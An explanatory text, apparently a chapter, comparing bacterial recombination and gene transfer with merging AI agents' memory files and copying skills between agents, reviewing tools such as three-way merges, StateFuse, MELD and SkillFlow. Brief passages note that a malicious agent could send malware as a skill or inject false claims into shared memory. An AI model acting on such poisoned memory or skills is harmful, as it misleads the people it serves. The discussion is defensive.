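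That result assumes that any two strains are equally likely to exchange genes. When the researchers made recombination less likely between more distant strains, clusters formed even at high rates. In *Recombination and the nature of bacterial speciation*, Fraser, Hanage and Spratt (2007) went on to conclude that, at realistic rates of recombination, this barrier is too weak to split a species by itself. They proposed the term *clonal divergence* for lineages that drift apart because they exchange few genes, and *sexual speciation* for cases where something has to interrupt the exchange before lineages can diverge. A difference in habitat or way of life may help to interrupt it. *Life in sediments fosters ‘sexual’ speciation in the Shewanella baltica complex* describes three groups of bacteria that live in the same sediments and are diverging through a combination of recombination and ecological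 specialisation.

In these models, and apparently in nature, a population that multiplies only by division can behave like a sexual one if recombination is frequent enough relative to mutation. Far less than one exchange per division can be enough.

### Evidence that recombination speeds adaptation

Cooper's experiment on *E. coli* shows that even rare gene exchange can matter. He measured the transfer of chromosomal genes at about one gene per 10,000 cells per generation, which was several orders of magnitude above the mutation rate, even in his high-mutation strains. Recombination gave a larger benefit at the high mutation rate, and the difference was statistically significant with eight populations in each condition (p = 0.038).

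To test the explanation, Cooper followed mutations in a gene called *spoT*. In two populations without recombination, he compared cells that had the mutation with cells from the same population and date that lacked it. Early on, the mutants were 3.4% fitter in one population and 4.6% fitter in the other. Later they were 2.6% and 0.1% less fit, respectively. The mutants had not become less fit relative to the original ancestor, so their rivals must have acquired beneficial mutations of their own. This was a direct observation of the clonal interference that the Fisher-Muller effect depends on. In the recombining populations, the mutants kept their advantage.

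Cooper found that *spoT* mutations took over faster with recombination, but the difference was significant on one statistical test (p = 0.018) and not quite on another that assumes less about the data (p = 0.066). Recombination might also have helped by separating good mutations from harmful ones in the same genome, though Cooper estimated that this could have mattered in only one of the three recombining populations he checked.

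*The Population and Evolutionary Dynamics of Homologous Gene Recombination in Bacteria* identifies four experiments that tested whether recombination speeds bacterial adaptation. Cooper's experiment and one on the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* found that it did, while one on *E. coli* and one on *Acinetobacter baylyi* did not. The study's own simulations were broadly consistent with three of the four, and its researchers set aside the negative *E. coli* result because that experiment's design was too different to compare. Peabody and colleagues later found that *E. coli* populations with both sexual recombination and a raised mutation rate outperformed all the others, though chance strongly affected which mutations ended up together.

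### Is gene exchange a side effect?

Cooper supplied the plasmid himself, so his results don't explain why bacteria exchange genes in nature. In 2001 the microbiologist Rosemary Redfield argued that this exchange is largely an accidental result of processes that evolved for other reasons.

Her main evidence is that the genes specific to conjugation are on the plasmid and those for transduction are on the virus. She found no host genes that specifically promote either process. If transferring chromosomal genes benefited the bacteria, we would expect some of their own genes to promote it. The simpler explanation is that plasmids and viruses evolved to spread themselves and sometimes take host DNA along.

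The enzymes that splice DNA into the chromosome belong to the host, but they also repair DNA and restart its replication when it stalls. Losing any one of three of the genes for these enzymes, *ruvA*, *ruvB* or *ruvC*, halves cell survival even when no gene exchange is possible, so their role in repair and replication is enough to explain why the genes exist.

Redfield also warned against judging gene exchange by the genomes we see today. These contain many useful foreign genes, but natural selection has removed most of the harmful ones. New combinations of genes, like mutations, are more often harmful than useful.

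Transformation is harder to explain this way, because the genes for competence are on the cell's own chromosome. Redfield proposed that bacteria take up DNA as food. Cells constantly need the nucleotides in DNA, which take a lot of energy to make, and DNA is plentiful in mucus, where many competent species live. In the laboratory, cells break down most of the DNA they take up. *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium of the human airways, becomes competent when its preferred energy sources run out and certain nucleotides are scarce. Damage to its DNA does not trigger competence.

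Redfield admitted that she could not explain some features of competence. *H. influenzae* and *N. meningitidis* preferentially take up DNA from their own or closely related species, which seems odd if DNA from any species would serve as food.

The main rival theory is that bacteria use the DNA for repair. *The Origin and the Adaptive Function of Genetic Recombination in Sexual Reproduction* defends it, and argues that transformation has the essential features of sex because DNA from two sources combines into a new genome. Michod (2008) also counts transformation as sex, noting that in many single-celled species sex occurs only occasionally, mostly under stress, and separately from reproduction. The evidence for the repair theory comes from *B. subtilis*, which survives ultraviolet damage better if it receives DNA afterwards rather than beforehand. However, *Could DNA uptake be a side effect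 of bacterial adhesion* observes that cells destroy much of the DNA they would need for repair. It favours a third explanation, that uptake is a by-product of how bacteria stick to surfaces and move along them.

*Costs and benefits of natural transformation in Acinetobacter baylyi* reports experiments in which cells that could take up DNA competed with cells that couldn't. Uptake gave an advantage whether or not the cells had ultraviolet damage, and whether the DNA came from the same species or a different one. The advantage did not depend on recombination, which made cells with ultraviolet damage less likely to survive. This fits Redfield's view well, though the experiments measured only immediate effects, and any benefit from new gene combinations would take longer to appear.

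That long-term benefit is the strongest reason to disagree with Redfield. *Why do bacteria engage in homologous recombination?* (2009) examines the hypothesis that selection maintains recombination because the variety it generates helps populations adapt, as sex does in animals and plants. Cooper's results show that such a benefit is possible, but not that it is large or regular enough to have preserved the machinery. Even if it were, Redfield's point about where the conjugation genes are would still hold.

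Part of the dispute is about definitions. In Sandwalk's *Do Bacteria Have Sex?* (2012), a biology blogger who had debated the point with Redfield counts any exchange of genes between individuals as sex. Redfield reserves the word for processes that evolved because of the benefits of exchange. By her definition, bacteria may not have sex at all, even though their populations can be as thoroughly mixed as that of *N. gonorrhoeae*. Forked agents could be merged for the benefits of exchange and still mix little. The firm merges its assistants to combine what they have learned, but it could do so too rarely to have much effect on the population.

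### Can bacteria still have a family tree?

In 1999 the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle argued that if genes of every kind have moved between lineages, a tree is the wrong way to represent the history of life. Biologists had been reconstructing a universal tree of life from the sequences of a few genes, chiefly one that encodes part of the ribosome, but different genes from the same organisms were giving different trees. The usual response was to look for better methods or better genes, and Doolittle argued that neither would help. A gene's tree shows the history of that gene, and the organism's other genes may have come from elsewhere.

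The main reply is that a core of genes still tracks descent. In *Recombination produces coherent bacterial species clusters in both core and accessory genomes*, Marttinen, Croucher and colleagues (2015) define the *core genome* as the genes found throughout a species and the *accessory genome* as those found in only some of its members. Most genes that bacteria gain or lose are accessory genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance. Recombination can change core genes too, but the new DNA must usually closely match the DNA it replaces, so it tends to come from a close relative and distorts the tree less. Their model, which combined these processes, reproduced the main features of 616 genomes of *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia.

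*Neisseria* is a hard test for the reply, because its species live in the same part of the body and recombine often. Hanage, Fraser and Spratt (2005), in *Fuzzy species among recombinogenic bacteria*, sequenced seven core genes in 770 strains from 11 named species. Single genes were a poor guide to species, because the same versions turned up in several of them. When the researchers joined the seven sequences, the three most numerous species formed separate clusters. Transfers affect different genes in different strains, so joining the sequences averages out much of the distortion, while the signal of common descent is present in all seven.

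A few strains still fell between two of the clusters, which is why the researchers called such species "fuzzy". Hanage (2013), in *Fuzzy species revisited*, later stressed that recombination can move core genes between species as well. The core therefore doesn't record descent alone, and a tree built from it is an average over genes with partly different histories. This answers Doolittle well for closely related bacteria, where the average is clear, but less well for the deepest branches of the tree of life, where transfers have had far more time to build up and fewer genes remain that every species shares.

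## Merging the memory files of two agents

An agent's memory is usually a set of text files, so combining two memories resembles ordinary document merging. The hard part is deciding what to do when the two versions disagree.

### The three-way merge

On Friday the office manager wants a single invoice assistant again. Suppose both copies have also recorded the accountant's new email address, and each has changed how long it waits before reminding a late payer. The table shows the result of a three-way merge, with Monday's file as the merge base.

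| Entry | Monday | Sales copy | Accounts copy | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest customer's currency | no entry | euros | no entry | euros |
| Payment deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Accountant's email | old address | new address | new address | new address |
| First reminder to late payers | after 7 days | after 10 days | after 3 days | conflict |

When only one copy has added, changed or deleted an entry, the merged file includes that change. When both copies made the same change, the merged file includes it once. When they made different changes to the same entry, nothing in the three files shows which is right, so the tool reports a *conflict* and leaves the choice to a person or another program.

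The Friday files also differ on the payment deadline, but the merge resolves this automatically because only the accounts copy changed the entry. The result could still be wrong if the sales copy quoted thirty days to new customers all week, which its memory file would not show. A three-way merge does not consider whether a copy relied on an entry it did not edit.

*p4 vs git for ai coding agents*, from the version-control vendor Perforce, explains that using an older ancestor as the base can give wrong results. Suppose both copies adopt the merged file on Friday and work for another week, during which the accounts copy changes the deadline back to thirty days. The correct base for the second merge is Friday's file, which has fourteen. Only the accounts copy has changed the entry since then, so the merge gives thirty. If the manager mistakenly used Monday's file, which has thirty, the sales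 copy would seem to have made the only change, and the merge would give fourteen without showing a conflict. Agents that merge repeatedly therefore need a record of their earlier merges, such as the one Git keeps.

### Concatenation and union

The simplest alternative is to paste one file after the other. This needs no base and discards nothing. The Friday files have 46 and 43 lines, so the result has 89, with 38 lines appearing twice. Removing the repeats gives a *union merge* of 51 lines. It contains both payment deadlines and both reminder times, with no sign that they are incompatible. A union merge also restores any note that one copy deleted and the other kept.

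The difference between a union and a three-way merge is easy to write down. Let B be the set of lines in Monday's file, and S and A the sets in the sales and accounts files. Then

M = (S ∪ A) − (B − S) − (B − A)

B − S contains the lines the sales copy removed, and B − A contains the lines the accounts copy removed. A changed line counts as one line removed and another added. The formula drops the thirty-day deadline and leaves 50 lines. Both reminder times remain because each is a new line that neither copy removed. To report them as a conflict, the tool has to identify them as different versions of the same entry.

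Git detects conflicts by position. *Merge-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models resolve merge conflicts, explains that a conflict arises when both versions edit the same part of the base document. Position is a poor guide to whether notes in a memory file contradict each other. If both copies add notes at the end of MEMORY.md, Git reports a conflict even though the notes are unrelated. If the accounts copy had left the old deadline alone and written the new one on a separate line further down, Git would have merged the files cleanly and kept both deadlines.

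Brown (2026), in *Shape-Aware Three-Way Merge for RDF Knowledge Graphs*, instead uses the data's schema to define a conflict. His system stores facts as a subject, a property and a value, and several software agents and people write to it. The schema limits how many values a property can have. For example, a person may have any number of email addresses but only one date of birth. The merge reports a conflict when both sides have changed the same property of the same subject and the combined values exceed the limit. It also reports one when one side deletes the value of a single-valued property and the other side replaces it.

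Brown compared eight merge methods on simulated edits, in five runs with 200 edits on each side. The data contained 33 conflicts that a comparison of facts could detect, and his method reported exactly those. Git's line merge, applied to a file with a stable order, found 23 of them but produced 41 to 59 questions per run, most of them unnecessary. A plain union produced no questions but left 53 to 72 schema violations per run. A "last writer wins" rule, where one side's value replaces the other's, silently dropped 7 to 16 facts per run.

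Brown points out that his method's perfect score is not evidence that it works, because the schema that defines a conflict for the method also defines the right answers. The experiment does measure how much worse the alternatives perform. Brown also ran the method with deliberately wrong schemas. Extra limits in the schema led to needless questions, while missing limits let conflicts through silently.

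### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can read both files and write a merged one. It could recognise that "customers pay within fourteen days" and "standard terms: 30 days" are about the same thing, wherever they appear in the two files. But the model can also drop or alter a fact, and the merged file won't show the change.

*MEMOIR* (2026), a method for tidying an agent's memory, includes checks against losing information. It prompts a model to combine related entries into one shorter entry that preserves every unique fact. If entries conflict, the model must keep both, with their dates or conditions. The new text replaces the old only if it passes three tests. A panel of model judges must vote by at least 60% that nothing was lost, at least 45% of the originals' content words must survive, and the text must be no longer than 90% of the originals' combined length. The method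 merges entries within one agent's memory, but the same prompt and checks would suit merging the memories of two forks. Information could still be lost, since a rewrite can pass when 40% of the judges' votes are that something is missing.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares concatenating notes with rewriting them. The notes came from successive work sessions on a software project, with outdated and irrelevant notes mixed in. Each method produced a document of at most 1,700 characters, from which a language model then answered questions. Concatenation scored 0.52, a single rewrite 0.51, and a summary that the model updated after each session 0.70. The paper's own method, which stores each fact under a fixed heading with its source and date, scored 0.83.

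The single rewrite did worst on questions about where a fact had come from, scoring zero against concatenation's 0.50. It was better than concatenation at leaving out stale facts (0.78 against 0.67). On a second test, built from the commit history of the public Codex repository, the single rewrite scored highest at 0.61, while the researchers' own method scored 0.51 and concatenation 0.18. The ranking therefore depends on the material, and the length limit probably hurt concatenation in both tests.

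Zhou and colleagues handle disagreements by comparing evidence. A fact backed by code outranks a person's note, and a note already marked as stale ranks lowest. The weaker claim stays in memory, marked as contested. If the evidence is equally strong, the newer claim wins, and a language model chooses only if recency doesn't settle it. On 75 questions whose sources contradicted each other, this method was right 97% of the time, compared with 63% for a single model reading all the sources and 32% for naively combining several agents' findings. All of these figures come from one model, Qwen3-Max.

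### GitOfThoughts and the two-worker merge

*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) stores an agent's reasoning in Git as well as its notes. The agent works on each problem in a separate repository. On a multiple-choice question, it argues for each of the four options in turn. Each scored line of thought becomes a *commit*, a saved snapshot linked to the one before it. Git's notes hold the scores, and its tags mark which attempts succeeded or failed. Abandoned attempts stay in the history, so a person can later compare a failed line of reasoning with a successful one. After each problem, the agent writes a short lesson that leaves out the answer and saves it to a long-lived branch called *memory*. It later searches that branch with Git's ordinary search commands.

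Because the lessons are in Git, two agents' memories can be merged with Git's merge command. The researchers tried this with two worker processes. Each copied a central repository and collected lessons on its own branch, about subjects the other did not cover. A coordinating program merged the branches without conflicts, as one would expect when the subjects don't overlap. The researchers then planted five pairs of contradictory lessons. Git reported all five as conflicts. Concatenating the same lessons kept all five contradictions and gave no warning.

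The result of a Git merge depends on how the files are named. If a file's name is a hash, a short code computed from its contents, two different lessons always get different names. Git adds both files and never reports a conflict, even when the lessons contradict each other. This is a union merge and has the same flaw as concatenation. Git reports conflicts only if there is one file per topic. Two agents that have learned different things about payment deadlines then both write to a file such as *payment-deadline.md*, so Git compares two versions of the same file. The file name has a role similar to that of matching DNA sequence in bacterial recombination.

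This works only if both agents choose the same name, and in Brown's data independent writers often did not. Besides the 33 visible conflicts, his simulation contained 21 cases where the two sides used different names for the same thing, and none of the eight methods found any of them. He also replayed 93 cases from a live system in which people had later declared two names to mean the same thing, and his merge detected none. About half were different spellings of the same commit identifier, which a simple normalising rule could fix. The rest were different English phrases for the same idea. A commercial decision model that Brown tried as an extra step recovered 14 of the 93 and wrongly matched one other pair. Such false matches are a reason to keep suspected duplicates on file, as *MELD* (2026), a protocol for sharing knowledge between agents, does.

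The two-worker run tested only whether the merge machinery works. The lessons were placeholder text that no model had learned from experience, and nobody measured whether an agent did better with the merged memory. Shekar and colleagues planned to test this by having two agents build up real lessons in separate fields, then comparing how accurately an agent answers questions from both fields with the merged memory, with each agent's own memory, and with a plain concatenation of the two. They expected little or no difference in accuracy, and they do not appear to have published a result.

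### Does a better-stocked memory help?

Their pessimism comes from the rest of the study, which tested whether memories of past problems improve accuracy. The researchers ran the same agent without memory and with four kinds of memory: a text file, a database searched by similarity of meaning, a graph of linked concepts, and Git. On 500 mathematics problems, the model got 66.6% right without memory and between 65.8% and 68.2% with it, depending on the kind. None of these differences was larger than chance would explain. Asking the model five times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 70.0%. In an early trial with 40 science questions, the Git memory seemed to add 15 percentage points, but the gain shrank to one point when the researchers repeated the trial with 98 questions.

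They then varied how closely a stored example resembled the problem at hand, as measured by *cosine similarity*, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is 1 when they are the same. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on about 200 hard mathematics problems for a model with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion.

| Stored example | Average similarity | 7B model | 32B model |
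|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem | 1.00 | +12.0 | +28.5 |
| The same problem, reworded | 0.95 | +13.5 | +22.5 |
| Same method, different numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated problem | 0.12 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Only the first two rows differ reliably from zero. Shekar and colleagues conclude that memory helps above a similarity of about 0.8, where the model can roughly retrieve the answer, and that the model doesn't learn a method from a worked example. The larger model made much better use of near-copies but was no better at transferring a method. The exact threshold is less certain than the pattern, because no group of examples in the tests had an average similarity between 0.72 and 0.95.

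If this held for all memory, merging two forks would help only when the merged agent met a task that one of them had already done almost exactly. That would still be quite useful for an invoice assistant, since the same suppliers send similar invoices every month. But the tests used exam problems, which a good enough model can solve from general knowledge. The study shows little about the value of merging facts that no model can deduce, such as that a particular customer wants its invoices in euros. The researchers also say their result does not cover frontier models or richer records of past work.

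Later studies with other systems have found larger benefits from memory. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 chose a wider range of relevant tools and gave more accurate final answers when they had lessons from earlier tasks, whether the lessons came from successes, failures or both. *Use and Disuse* (2026) moved an agent's memory from household tasks to simulated science experiments. Its system, Hippocam, made 78.9% progress on the new tasks, about 30 points more than an agent without that kind of memory. Shekar and colleagues used the same science benchmark, but their agent scored about 12% with or without memory, which was too low for a fair test of memory.

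None of these gains came from merging. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) comes closer with ShareMem, a system that combines lessons from many users' agents into a shared pool. ShareMem condenses each user's experience separately before adding it to the pool. This produced a smaller pool and better scores than writing to the pool directly from raw conversations. However, the study's main comparison measures private and shared memory together, so it is unclear how much the sharing contributed.

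### StateFuse: merging in any order

Git merges two branches at a time and stops at a conflict until someone resolves it. With a hundred forks, this could create a long queue of decisions, and the result could depend on the order of the merges. *StateFuse* (Li and Luo, 2026) describes a memory that avoids both problems. It builds on *conflict-free replicated data types*, data structures that let copies on different machines change independently and still end up identical.

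In StateFuse, an agent only adds records to a log and never edits them. Each record has a unique identifier and may state a claim, such as "payment deadline: 30 days", or retract an earlier one. To merge two logs, StateFuse takes their union. A hundred forks can therefore be merged in any order, and any fork merged more than once, without changing the final log.

Retractions serve the same purpose as the merge base. Suppose the accounts copy adds "14 days" and retracts "30 days". After the merge, the log contains all three records, but only the fourteen-day claim is active. If the accounts copy had added "14 days" without retracting "30 days", both claims would be active. The schema allows only one payment deadline, so StateFuse would list the two as a conflict. The merge would still go through, and the conflict would stay unresolved until an agent needed the deadline. A program called a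 *resolver* may then pick a value or decline to choose, but it can't change the log, so another agent can look at the same conflict later, perhaps with better information.

An agent can retract a single record, or every record with a given value for a given entry. The broader retraction lets a fork correct something it heard from another fork without having the original record's identifier. It also applies to records that arrive afterwards, so a fork that merges late can't reintroduce an outdated value. The drawback is that if the firm really does go back to thirty days, the same rule will suppress a new thirty-day claim under that entry.

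The experiments support the claim that StateFuse makes contradictions visible to the agent, but not that it improves accuracy. Li and Luo tested it on 282 questions with conflicting facts from MemoryAgentBench, a public test of agent memory. StateFuse answered 97.5% correctly, and so did every other method tested, including one that kept only the latest value. On this test, the latest fact was usually the right one. StateFuse showed the agent a contradiction on every question, as did a plain list of all the values, while the latest-value memory showed none.

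When the resolver declined to answer in unclear cases, accuracy fell to 64.9%, while wrong answers still made up 2.1% of the total. Wrong answers had made up at most 2.5% before, so on this test declining to answer lost about a third of the correct answers and prevented almost no errors.

Caution did help in a second, artificial test, where agents could check a doubtful fact before acting on it. Agents always acted correctly when their memory preserved disagreement. When the memory had already reduced each entry to one value, they acted correctly 60% of the time and made confident mistakes the other 40%. A plain list again did as well as StateFuse. StateFuse's clearest advantage was in correcting errors. Broad retraction succeeded in every case tested, whereas retraction by identifier failed whenever the agent lacked the identifier. Li and Luo acknowledge that they have not tested the system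 on a large set of records from agents doing real work.

### The merge command in Git Context Controller

*Git Context Controller* combines rewriting and union in one merge. Each branch has a detailed log of what the agent observed, thought and did, and a file of summaries written at milestones. All branches share one plan for the project. Before a merge, the system retrieves the other branch's summaries and the reasons for its plan. It then writes a new summary and a new detailed account that cover both branches, and updates the shared plan. It keeps the steps from both detailed logs and labels each one with the branch it came from.

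This division makes sense because a summary has to be short and coherent, while a log has to be complete. If the new summary drops something, the agent can still find it in the log.

The developers measured the value of each part on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, using Claude 4 Sonnet. Without structured memory, the model solved 67.2%. The plan, summaries, logs and project details together raised this to 77.8%, and adding branches and merges brought it to 80.2%. The developers tested branching and merging together, so this last gain of 12 problems may come mostly from trying alternatives separately rather than from merging. Because these branches soon rejoin, the result does not extend to forks that have worked apart for a week.

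### What developers ship

Current products that merge agents' memories mostly merge copies that have been separate only briefly. Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, keeps each agent's memory files in a Git repository and, according to its documentation, records every edit as a commit. When a user sets up a new agent, several helper agents read past coding sessions in parallel. Each writes to its own working copy of the repository, and Letta merges the results into the main memory. A background helper also reviews recent conversations in a separate working copy and writes down what it finds useful. By Letta's account, these helpers rejoin the agent soon after separating from it. Letta claims in *context repositories* that Git removes a bottleneck, since an agent previously had to process its experiences one after another.

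Other tools differ mainly in what they compare. *agent memory*, which stores notes as text in a project's repository, includes a program that merges them section by section. This should give some of the benefit of one file per topic while keeping the notes together. Lasting changes require a person's review. *When branches remember differently*, from the developers of the product Memoir, argues that line-based merging suits code but not memory, and claims that their tool "merges meaning".

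Some developers avoid merging. Guo's Rekal, described in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026), gives each author a separate branch and only ever adds records to it. Two authors never edit the same file, so Git has nothing to reconcile, but whoever reads the records still has to deal with any contradictions between them. GitHub (2026) considered running a background service to remove duplicates, resolve conflicts and discard stale notes in its Copilot agents' memories, but had reservations about doing this at its scale.

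Persona files need more care than notes, because a badly merged SOUL.md affects everything the agent does, while a wrong payment deadline affects only some invoices. For MEMORY.md, a cautious firm could do a three-way merge by giving a language model Monday's version and a list of what each copy has changed since, and asking it to settle any conflicts and produce a merged file. Including Monday's version helps preserve deletions that the model might otherwise undo. For SOUL.md, the firm could accept a change that only one copy made and refer the file to a person if both had changed it, since two changes to a persona can be compatible line by line and still work badly together. If the sales copy has learned to settle small disputes generously and the accounts copy to insist on the contract, a merged file with both instructions would contain no textual conflict, but the assistant's response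 to a customer complaint would depend on which instruction it happened to follow.

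## Copying a single skill or fact between agents

Merging two whole memories means settling every difference between them, but often an agent needs only one skill or fact that another has, such as the accounts copy's bank rule. Copying it leaves the recipient the same individual and takes nothing from the donor, as in bacterial conjugation.

Agents can copy a fact or a *skill*, which is a reusable procedure for a type of task. Skills range from plain-language playbooks to Python scripts and plugins from online marketplaces, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

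### Asking for help or copying the skill

Suppose the sales copy has to plan a customer visit but can't look up traffic. It can ask another agent that can each time, or it can get the code and do the lookup itself. In *SkillFlow*, Tagkopoulos, Li and Tagkopoulos (2025) built a system for copying the code.

A skill in SkillFlow is a Python function. When an agent receives a request, it uses a language model to list the skills required. If it lacks one, it checks its own register of which agents have which skills and asks an owner for the code. The owner replies with the function as plain text. The requesting agent adds the function to its own code, updates its register and restarts. It can then run the skill itself and supply it to others.

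The researchers use three costs to work out when copying pays. Each agent pays a communication cost C when the two exchange messages, whichever agent runs the skill pays an execution cost E, and the buyer pays a one-off price B. Asking for help n times costs the requesting agent nC. Buying the skill and using it n times costs C + B + nE. Buying is therefore cheaper when

n > (B + C) / (C − E)

as long as C is greater than E. If running the skill costs at least as much as asking, buying never pays.

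One of their simulations used average costs of B = 14, E = 2 and C = 4. At exactly those costs, the first use of a bought skill costs 20, compared with 4 for asking, and each later use costs 2. Buying and asking both total 36 after nine uses, and buying is cheaper from the tenth. The owner also saves, because it no longer has to answer and run the skill each time. If one firm owns both agents, the price only moves money within the firm, and copying is cheaper from the second use.

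The simulation ran 400 tasks that drew on 20 skills. At first the buyer paid 141.6% more per task than an agent that always asked. After 100 tasks it paid 40.1% more, and after 400 it paid 16.9% less. Together, the buyer and owner saved 65.8% after 400 tasks. The costs of individual skills varied widely around the averages, so some must have cost more to run than to ask for. The simulated agent bought those too, so a more selective buyer would have done better.

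### The calendar experiment

Tagkopoulos and colleagues then tested SkillFlow with three agents running GPT-4o-mini. One was a calendar assistant that started with none of the seven skills its tasks might need. The second could check the weather and find and book fishing spots, and the third could check traffic, find coffee shops, and find and book restaurants. The calendar assistant received 20 tasks, such as arranging coffee with Bob when traffic is light. In the comparison condition, it had to ask the other agents every time it needed one of their skills.

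Over 20 runs, the assistant with SkillFlow was on average significantly faster from the fourth iteration (p = 0.0064), and by the last iteration its run time was 46.4% lower. The abstract gives a gain of 24.8% in time and cost, with the same p-value. The 24.8% does not appear in the results, and the calendar experiment measured time but not cost.

The time saving is plausible because the assistant no longer needed a conversation for each lookup. But the experiment used only one small model and a few simple skills, and the researchers assumed every transfer would succeed. They also warn that a malicious agent could send malware in place of a skill.

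The researchers compare SkillFlow with lateral (or horizontal) gene transfer. In their view, a new skill helps an agent adapt to its environment much as an acquired resistance gene helps a bacterium. They suggest that copied functions could change and undergo selection, and that some might take on new uses, as duplicated genes sometimes do. They did not test this part of the analogy. Unlike a plasmid, which carries the genes for the equipment that moves it during conjugation, a SkillFlow function moves only when another agent asks for it.

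### How MELD tests an incoming fact

A broken function usually fails when an agent runs it, but a wrong fact may give no sign. *MELD* describes a test that each agent's memory applies to every claim it receives. The test uses three signals:

- *Claim key.* This is a hash of the claim's text and its scope, such as the EU. Two keys match only if the scope is the same and the texts are identical after minor clean-up.
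- *Similarity.* This is the cosine similarity of the two texts.
- *Contradiction.* A small language model judges whether one claim contradicts the other.

MELD runs a series of checks in a fixed order and stops at the first that applies. The table uses the researchers' example of an agent in the EU whose memory contains the claim that a company must retain customer data for seven years.

| Incoming claim | Outcome | Effect on the memory |
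|---|---|---|
| Any claim that is out of date or already marked as overruled | Reject | None |
| A claim unlike anything in memory (similarity below 0.12) | Insert | Adds it as a new active claim |
| "Customer data must be deleted after two years" (EU) | Conflict | Keeps both claims and links them as contradictory |
| "We are required to retain customer data for seven years" (EU) | Merge | Files the paraphrase under the original and retires it |
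| The same paraphrase, but for the US | Relate | Keeps both claims active and links them |

The check for contradictions comes before the one for duplicates because contradictory sentences often look alike. Without a matching key, two claims merge only if their similarity is at least 0.90, their scopes and dates are compatible, and the sender has at least as much authority as the source of the existing claim. A paraphrase from a less authoritative sender becomes a related claim instead.

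MELD's "reject" outcome keeps out stale and overruled claims, but not false ones. A false claim that resembles nothing in memory becomes active at once. If a false claim contradicts an existing one, MELD records the disagreement and leaves it for a person or a higher authority to settle.

The researchers tested the classification on 104 pairs of claims they had constructed, split equally among duplicates, related facts, contradictions and unrelated facts. MELD wrongly merged one of the 78 pairs it should have kept apart, and seven when they removed the contradiction check. It caught 96% of the contradictions, but about a quarter of the pairs it flagged as contradictory did not contradict each other. The researchers had tuned the thresholds on similar material, including one of the same pairs, so these results probably overstate MELD's accuracy somewhat. In a more natural sample of 48 pairs,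 MELD found all eight contradictions and raised 13 false alarms.

Another experiment divided the facts needed for 200 questions among three agents, with some duplication, and combined them in a shared memory using MELD. A search that returned five items found 63.0% of the relevant facts, compared with 61.9% for a single memory that received everything directly and 59.5% for a plain union. The union did worse because paraphrases took up some of the five results. MELD's advantage was modest, and the experiment measured how well agents could find facts, not whether the facts were true.

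The result also depends on the order in which claims arrive, because MELD compares each one with what the memory already holds. The researchers delivered the same 16 claims in 200 different orders and got 177 different sets of links. Agents that receive the same updates still eventually agree on whether each claim is active or overruled. After a simulated network failure, they agreed in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 11 under a rule that kept the latest update.

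### Comparison with bacterial defences

Many bacteria have *restriction enzymes*, which cut DNA at particular short sequences. The cell protects its own DNA by attaching small chemical marks at those sites, so the enzymes mostly destroy DNA from cells that mark theirs differently. MELD's first check is comparable. Members of a group share a secret key, and a memory ignores any message that lacks a valid code made with that key.

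Both checks test where something came from, not what it does, so they don't stop a harmful plasmid with the right marks from a cell of the same strain, or a dishonest member of a MELD group with the right key. The researchers acknowledge that such a member could publish false claims or pose as an authority. They designed MELD to cope with crashes and delays, and leave deliberate deception to future work.

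Some bacteria also have CRISPR systems, which store short pieces of DNA from past invaders and destroy incoming DNA that matches. The closest equivalent in MELD is the rejection of overruled claims, which works only if someone has marked the claim as overruled.

A fragment of chromosomal DNA enters the recipient's genome more easily if it resembles the DNA already there, whereas in MELD a claim enters most easily if it has no match, and a similar claim must pass further tests. MELD also keeps both versions of a claim, while recombination overwrites the old DNA.

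For skills, an admission test can also check permissions. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares tools to plasmids and proposes that an agent may acquire a tool only if it already has every permission the tool needs. An agent that can only read files could not acquire a tool that requires network access. The rule limits the damage a bad tool can do, but doesn't test whether the tool works well.

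Rotifer, an open-source project, aims to test that too. It is named after bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that reproduce asexually and have acquired genes from other species. The project calls its code modules "genes" and their movement between agents "horizontal logic transfer". In the Rotifer Protocol (2026) specification, agents look for genes that fill gaps in their abilities. Each gene passes through an automatic inspection, then a test in an isolated environment, then a 72-hour trial on fewer than 5% of agents. It must also reach minimum scores for performance and safety.

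Much of this is still planned. Rotifer Protocol's *Architecture Deep-Dive* lists the live trial as a future feature and says that transfers currently go through a central cloud registry, with direct exchange between agents to follow. The biological name "horizontal logic transfer" describes what the developers want the software to do, and their own descriptions of it include no measurements. There appears to be no independent evidence that the system works.

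### Skills that spread without helping

Like a plasmid, a skill can spread even if it harms its hosts, provided it reaches new ones fast enough. Suppose a useless skill makes agents slightly worse at their work, so the firm copies its carriers 7% less often than other agents, which matches Cooper's estimate of how much the F plasmid reduces its host's fitness. Suppose also that in each round, three other agents pick up the skill for every ten carriers. While the skill is rare, its carriers multiply by about 0.93 × 1.3 = 1.21 per round relative to the rest. A skill that starts in one agent in 1,000 will be in almost seven in 1,000 after ten rounds. It dies out only if fewer than about 7.5 agents per hundred carriers pick it up each round.

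Agents could easily pick up useless skills, because they usually choose a skill by its description before trying it. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied the history of 84,200 skills on GitHub. The most common reasons for changing a skill were to improve what it does and to make it easier for agents to find. Better descriptions help agents find good skills, but they can also help bad ones spread.

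Agents will use skills that do not clearly help them. A rewritten version of *SkillFlow*, by Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos, tests having agents search a library of about 35,000 public skills instead of asking other agents. On a benchmark whose tasks came with matching expert-written skills, which were added to the library, the search raised the success rate from 9.2% to 16.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks without matching skills, agents used a retrieved skill in 70.1% of tasks, but their success rate was 31.8%, compared with 34.8% without skills. That difference is within the range of chance.

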